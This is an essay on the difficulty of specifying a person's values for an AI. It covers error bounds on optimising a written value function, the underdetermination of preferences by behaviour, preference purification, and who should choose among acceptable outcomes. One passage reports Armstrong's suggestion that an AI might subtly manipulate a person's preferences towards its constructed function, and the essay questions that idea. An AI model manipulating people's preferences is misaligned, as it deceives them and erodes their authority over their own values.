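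If we add a third life that she would find unbearable, worth 0 but scored at 150 by the written function, the AI chooses it and she loses 100 points. The inequality is still true, but $\epsilon$ is now 150, so it guarantees only that she won't lose more than 300. A low average error wouldn't protect her either. If the function scored 10,000 outcomes and got only this one wrong, its average error would be 0.015 points, and the AI would still choose the unbearable life. A search for the highest score tends to find the outcomes that the function overrates.

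Some large errors are harmless. If the function scores the unbearable life at 50 instead of 150, it is still badly wrong, but law and music both score higher. Only two errors matter, as a more exact version of the bound makes clear:

$$v(x^*) - v(x_w) \le [v(x^*) - w(x^*)] + [w(x_w) - v(x_w)].$$

The first bracket is how much the function underrates the best outcome, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. Someone reviewing a written function should therefore check most carefully the outcomes it ranks highest.

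### When behaviour can't separate good candidates from bad ones

The bound doesn't help someone who can't tell whether a written function is close to the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone can't show this, even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

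A person can be modelled as a reward function, which scores her actions in each situation, and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce exactly that behaviour.

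If a woman practises the clarinet every evening, four different accounts of what she wants predict her behaviour equally well. She may want to play well and be fairly good at getting what she wants. She may want to play badly and be just as reliably bad at getting what she wants. She may want nothing and practise anyway, or she may want only to do whatever she is doing at each moment.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of such rival accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given account, and they find that choosing the simplest doesn't help. A program that describes the woman's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that she wants nothing. An account of what she really wants would be longer, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. Psychologists have found, for instance, that irrelevant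 numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both parts of a sensible account, so that she wants the opposite and plans against her own wants, also adds almost nothing to its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weak point in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Their claim that any sensible account is more complex than the silly ones is a conjecture, though they give good reasons for it.

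In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with physics. If two theories will always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one. The choice matters for an AI that acts for someone, because if it adopts the reversed account of the clarinettist, it will help her to play badly.

No kind of multiplicity is more harmful than this one. If a set contains both a value function and its exact opposite, its functions all agree on how two outcomes compare only when the outcomes tie, so the set can't settle anything she cares about. By contrast, the functions that leave both law and music open still rule out the routine job.

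Armstrong and Mindermann think the solution is to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that we can't get from observation. People already share some of these, since they often agree about what a friend wants and when she is being foolish. A very weak assumption, that people usually don't try to defeat their own aims, would rule out the reversed clarinettist. Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in a person's mental models, such as her thought that being rich would be better than being poor, so that two people who behave identically could still want different things. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out knowing what the clarinettist wants, but it does mean that the specification of her values will contain some assumptions that didn't come from her behaviour.

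### The precision fallacy

Even if we knew everything about someone's mind, we might not be able to derive a single value function from it, because her attitudes may not be that exact. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that even if a rational person must have complete and consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that a real person already has a particular set of them, or that there is one set she ought to adopt. Similarly, a law that every child must have a name doesn't determine what any child's name is.

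In Thoma's examples, you are choosing between two flats to rent. The first is small and far from nature, with a short commute and tasteful fixtures. The second is large and close to nature, with a long commute and tacky fixtures. You might choose the first after an annoying journey home and the second in an estate agent's office full of landscape photographs, and each time you might happily pay an extra euro for your choice. You would agree that the journey and the photographs are irrelevant. Your choices are therefore inconsistent, but this doesn't show which one was the mistake.

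If you prefer whichever of two flats has more advantages, your preferences among three other flats, C, D and E, form a cycle. You prefer D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Giving each feature a fixed weight removes the cycle. The table scores each feature as 0, 1 or 2 and gives the most important feature 50% of the weight. Commute gets 30%, or size does if commute is the most important, and the remaining feature gets 20%.

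| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature | Score if size matters most | Score if commute matters most | Score if nature matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| D | Medium | Short | Far | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every column is consistent, and every flat comes first in one of them, so being consistent gives you no reason to choose one flat over another.

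Declaring yourself indifferent doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose you are indifferent between C and D, but D's building also has flats of many other sizes, and the largest is clearly better than C. Your preferences would then have to determine the exact size at which a flat in that building becomes better than C, and Thoma doubts that your attitudes are that precise.

Vague desires cause a similar problem. You may want a tasteful flat, and think that replacing one ornate golden door handle could never make a tacky flat tasteful. Now imagine a long row of flats running from plainly tacky to plainly tasteful, each differing from the next by one such detail. You are indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but prefer the last flat to the first. To be consistent, you would have to prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere in the row, even though your desire for a tasteful flat gives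 you no reason to.

Attitudes to risk may be just as unsettled. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous pair of choices. The first is between €250 million for certain and a lottery with 100 tickets, of which ten pay €1.25 billion, 89 pay €250 million and one pays nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain prize in the first case and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. Under the standard theory, this combination is inconsistent if money is all they care about, because the two choices differ only in an 89% chance of a result that is the same whichever option they take. A person can become consistent by being cautious both times or bold both times, and there may be no fact about her that favours either.

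The statistician Leonard Savage made the forbidden pair of choices himself. He then considered a third choice, between a certain prize and a 10-in-11 chance of a prize five times as large. He preferred the certain prize, so he switched to the cautious option in Allais's second choice and said he had corrected an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see nothing wrong with his reasoning but see no reason to think that this particular line of thought led to the uniquely correct answer.

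### Purifying preferences

This matters in practice because economists and governments often want to measure how well a policy serves people whose own choices are inconsistent. Many behavioural economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the consistent preferences she would have without those mistakes. Critics and some supporters of this approach call it preference purification.

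Sometimes this is clearly right. If two companies sell the same electricity and someone pays the higher price because the tariffs confuse her, we can safely say she would rather pay less. Infante and colleagues object to extending the method to cases with no such benchmark. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend so much on how the question is asked, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

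Their main argument is about Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine an improved Joe, called SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited information, attention, reasoning power and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But there may be no formula for weighing them, in which case he can't work out which is better. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it.

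Even if a rational agent must have a fixed preference, one that SuperReasoner made up to meet that requirement would hardly be a preference that Joe had all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes each of us has an "inner rational agent" with complete preferences that our psychology prevents us from acting on.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It can rely on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of her psychology. This answers the psychological objection but not Thoma's, since the preferences in each column of the table fit together equally well. According to Thoma, Beck responds by allowing further reasons, such as reasons for favouring health, to decide between the columns.

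Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest project that they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment may need to assign every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none. She can do this without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a doctor who must decide for a patient could tidy up the patient's preferences to fit a formula, as long as the doctor doesn't claim that the tidied preferences were in the patient's mind from the start.

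### Ranking only what choices agree on

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel accept that a person's choices may not rank every pair of options. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they say that someone unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never takes the second when the first is available. Joe's choices don't rank cake against fruit, but if he never takes a stale sandwich when either is available, they rank both above the sandwich.

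The rule also breaks the cycle among the flats. Suppose you take E when all three are available. You took C when only C and E were available, so neither of those two ranks above the other. But you have never taken D when E was available, or C when D was available, so E ranks above D and D ranks above C. Only E has nothing above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that under weak assumptions their ranking never contains a cycle, and that no other standard can make more comparisons without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

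This resembles the earlier requirement that every value function in a set give the same answer, but here the agreement must hold across situations. It has the same weakness, because something that distorts every choice will distort the ranking too. For example, a customer who always picks the expensive electricity tariff unambiguously chooses it over the cheap one. A single careless choice can also prevent an unambiguous ranking, even if someone takes music over the routine job the other 999 times out of 1,000.

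Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices for such reasons, but require the analyst to justify each exclusion. They discuss a person who chooses one option in advance but the other when the time comes. One analyst might trust the earlier choice because she made it calmly, and another might trust the later one because she didn't fully appreciate the reward until then. Her choices alone don't show which analyst is right, so Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices and leave the two options unranked.

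When a person's preferences don't settle a choice, an analyst can appeal to an objective standard. If nothing in Joe favours cake or fruit, a cafeteria might put the fruit in front because it is healthier. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to do this, and it wouldn't go against what Joe wants. But the cafeteria would then be promoting his health, and it shouldn't claim to have discovered his true preference. Thoma suspects that analysts often treat an objective standard as a person's true preference. Supporters of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods for correcting attitudes to risk assume that people should be neutral about risk.

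Of these responses, Bernheim and Rangel's fits best with the idea that very different outcomes can satisfy the same values, because it doesn't make up a single best option. It is less useful to someone who has to act, since it may leave her with many options. The objective standard leaves her with fewer, but she can no longer say that they came only from the person's own values.

### Armstrong's free choices

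Armstrong wants a complete value function because he expects that powerful AI will soon make human values stable, and he thinks a single value function is less likely to drift than a set of values with gaps. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of his research programme, the AI infers most of a person's preferences, and people supply the assumptions it needs to do so correctly.

The programme starts with what he calls partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in only one respect. For example, someone may think a quarrel would be worse with witnesses around. The AI groups similar preferences, extends each group to rank all possible worlds in that respect, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up. It then adjusts the weights to reflect the person's wishes about her own values, such as a wish to be more generous.

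At nearly every step, the designer has to make a choice that the person's values don't dictate, such as how to group her preferences, which imaginary situations to ask about and how far to discount her answers about very strange ones. The designer must also choose between covering a single moment of her life, which may give too much influence to a passing urge, and covering a longer period, which gives her values more time to drift. Armstrong hoped that these choices "don't matter much" and that any reasonable way of making them would avoid disaster.

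He had two main reasons for this hope. First, the process uses all of a person's preferences, including very general ones. If some odd combination of her views on pain and autonomy implied that everyone should die, her strong preference against killing everyone would counteract that. Second, he argues in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* that a few quirks in the final value function should do little harm. He compares this to a government that fixes the price of bread and then does nothing more. Loaves shrink, bakers sell more cake, and most people are only slightly worse off.

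An AI could treat human quirks as the market treats the price of bread. For example, people fear terrorism far more than its death toll justifies. An AI that wanted to save lives and also respect this fear might use impressive but cheap security measures to make people feel safe, and put most of its effort into preventing more common causes of death. Armstrong called this "reasoning by weak analogy" and said the question needed more work.

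One commenter found the bread example worrying because an AI that can get around biases may also get around real preferences. Another replied that the AI would still be satisfying the fear as well as saving lives. This answers the worry only if the written function describes each preference accurately. People who want affordable bread because they are hungry don't get what they want when the loaves shrink, even if the price stays within the rule. Another reader doubted an earlier step of the process. He valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this value to all possible worlds, since he couldn't tell which physical systems have such experiences. Armstrong agreed that machine learning wasn't yet able to do this.

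The earlier examples also give mixed support to his hope. Moving the weight on preferences from 95% to 5% loses almost nothing when returns to resources level off quickly. With square-root returns, it loses 90% of the best available value if 95% is right. Designers could test their own case by doing the synthesis in several ways and scoring the outcome each version selects under all the other versions. If the scores are all close to the best available under each version, the free choices matter little. For Raz's chooser, the function that gives security 40% of the weight selects music, which scores 64, over law, which scores 56. The function that gives security 60% selects law at 64 over music at 56. Under each function, the outcome selected by the other therefore scores 87.5% as much as the best one. But the test can't detect a value that every version leaves out.

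### Is there a correct value function to find?

Some people think a person has one correct value function, which her advisers know only imperfectly. Others think her values are underdefined, so that several functions fit them equally well. The two views lead to different recommendations, but an outsider may not be able to tell which is right, because on either view law and music might each be acceptable given everything anyone knows.

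If one function is correct, her advisers should keep gathering evidence, because one career may really be 8 points better for her. In the meantime, they can assign each candidate function a probability of being correct and use those probabilities to average the functions. If her values are underdefined, no single function is correct, so more evidence won't identify one and the probabilities don't measure anything. The average is then just another way of making her values precise, and it represents her no better than the other functions do.

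The $2\epsilon$ bound is useful on either view. Suppose several functions are equally acceptable and none is true, but no two differ by more than $\epsilon$ on any outcome. Then an AI that optimises any one of them loses at most $2\epsilon$ by the standard of any other. The functions that give security 40% and 60% of the weight differ by at most 8 points on law, music and the routine job, so the bound is 16 points, though the actual loss is 8.

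Armstrong says his method constructs a person's value function instead of discovering it. He thinks it would be dangerous to assume that one already exists when nobody has a way of finding it. A commenter went further, arguing that once designers have chosen a model of a person and a method for learning her values, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its work against. On this view, designers can only try to model people as people want to be modelled. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

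A constructed value function can still be wrong. Two good biographies of the same person may differ a great deal, because each biographer has to decide which parts of the life to emphasise, but neither may get the basic facts wrong. Similarly, if a designer constructs someone's value function and it recommends the unbearable life, he can't excuse the mistake by saying that her values were underdefined.

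In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would give up trying to represent values with a single function. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values that may have no common measure, and they suggest models that give an outcome several scores, or a range of scores, instead of one. They think an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to negotiate and agree on, rather than simply maximise its user's preferences. Their approach avoids some false precision, but people will also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and the standards they agree on will still leave some choices open.

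### Who may choose among the outcomes that remain?

Suppose the values of Raz's chooser are well specified, and a career in either law or music would satisfy them. It might seem not to matter whether she or an AI makes the final choice, because if neither career is better, the AI can't give her the worse one.

But her choice may reveal something the specification missed. When a written function gives a score of 150 to an unbearable life that is actually worth 0, the person who would have to live it is well placed to notice the error. If the AI presents its three highest-scoring outcomes, she can reject that life and choose one worth 99 or 100. An AI that simply takes the highest score gives her the unbearable life.

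Unlike a coin, another person who fills the gap also has interests of his own. Imagine a careers office that deals with 1,000 people like her and steers them all into law because law firms pay it a fee. Each of them gets an acceptable career, and none can show that music would have been better for her. Yet the office has used the openness of their values for its own benefit. Thoma has a related worry that economists and officials who fill such gaps are more likely to rely on their own values than to choose at random.

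The person may also care who chooses. She may see a legal career as part of her own story if she chose it, but as an imposition if someone assigned it to her. If these are different outcomes, only one of them may satisfy her values. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a technical difficulty with describing the options this way. A planner can't offer her "law, chosen by her", and he can't learn anything about "law, chosen by the planner" from her past choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore leave the chooser's identity out of the description of the options. This lets the planner learn from her choices, but it ignores any importance she gives to making them.

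If her choice is also a commitment in Chang's sense, it gives her a new reason to stay with her career. An AI may be able to predict which career she would commit to, but its prediction doesn't commit her to anything.

Armstrong noticed that people tend to reject values simply because someone has imposed them. If an AI told a person what she really wanted, she would almost certainly disagree. He suggested involving her in constructing the value function so that she would be more willing to accept it. He also suggested that designers who were confident the function was fairly safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change the function, since people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. Letting her change it also seems better because, if several functions fit her values equally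 well, an AI that manipulates her into accepting one can't claim to be correcting a mistake.

A person can't make every choice herself. Cafeteria staff have to decide which food goes at the front of the counter, and someone with thousands of small decisions to make may be glad to leave most of them to others. She can also ask a friend or an AI to decide for her, and the decision still rests on her authority as long as she can take that authority back. Choices that shape other people's lives aren't hers alone to make, even when her values would accept any of the results.

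Whoever draws up the list of options also has power over the outcome. Narrowing 1,000 acceptable lives to one takes about ten halvings. If an AI cuts the list to two before asking the person to choose, it has already made about nine of those halvings.
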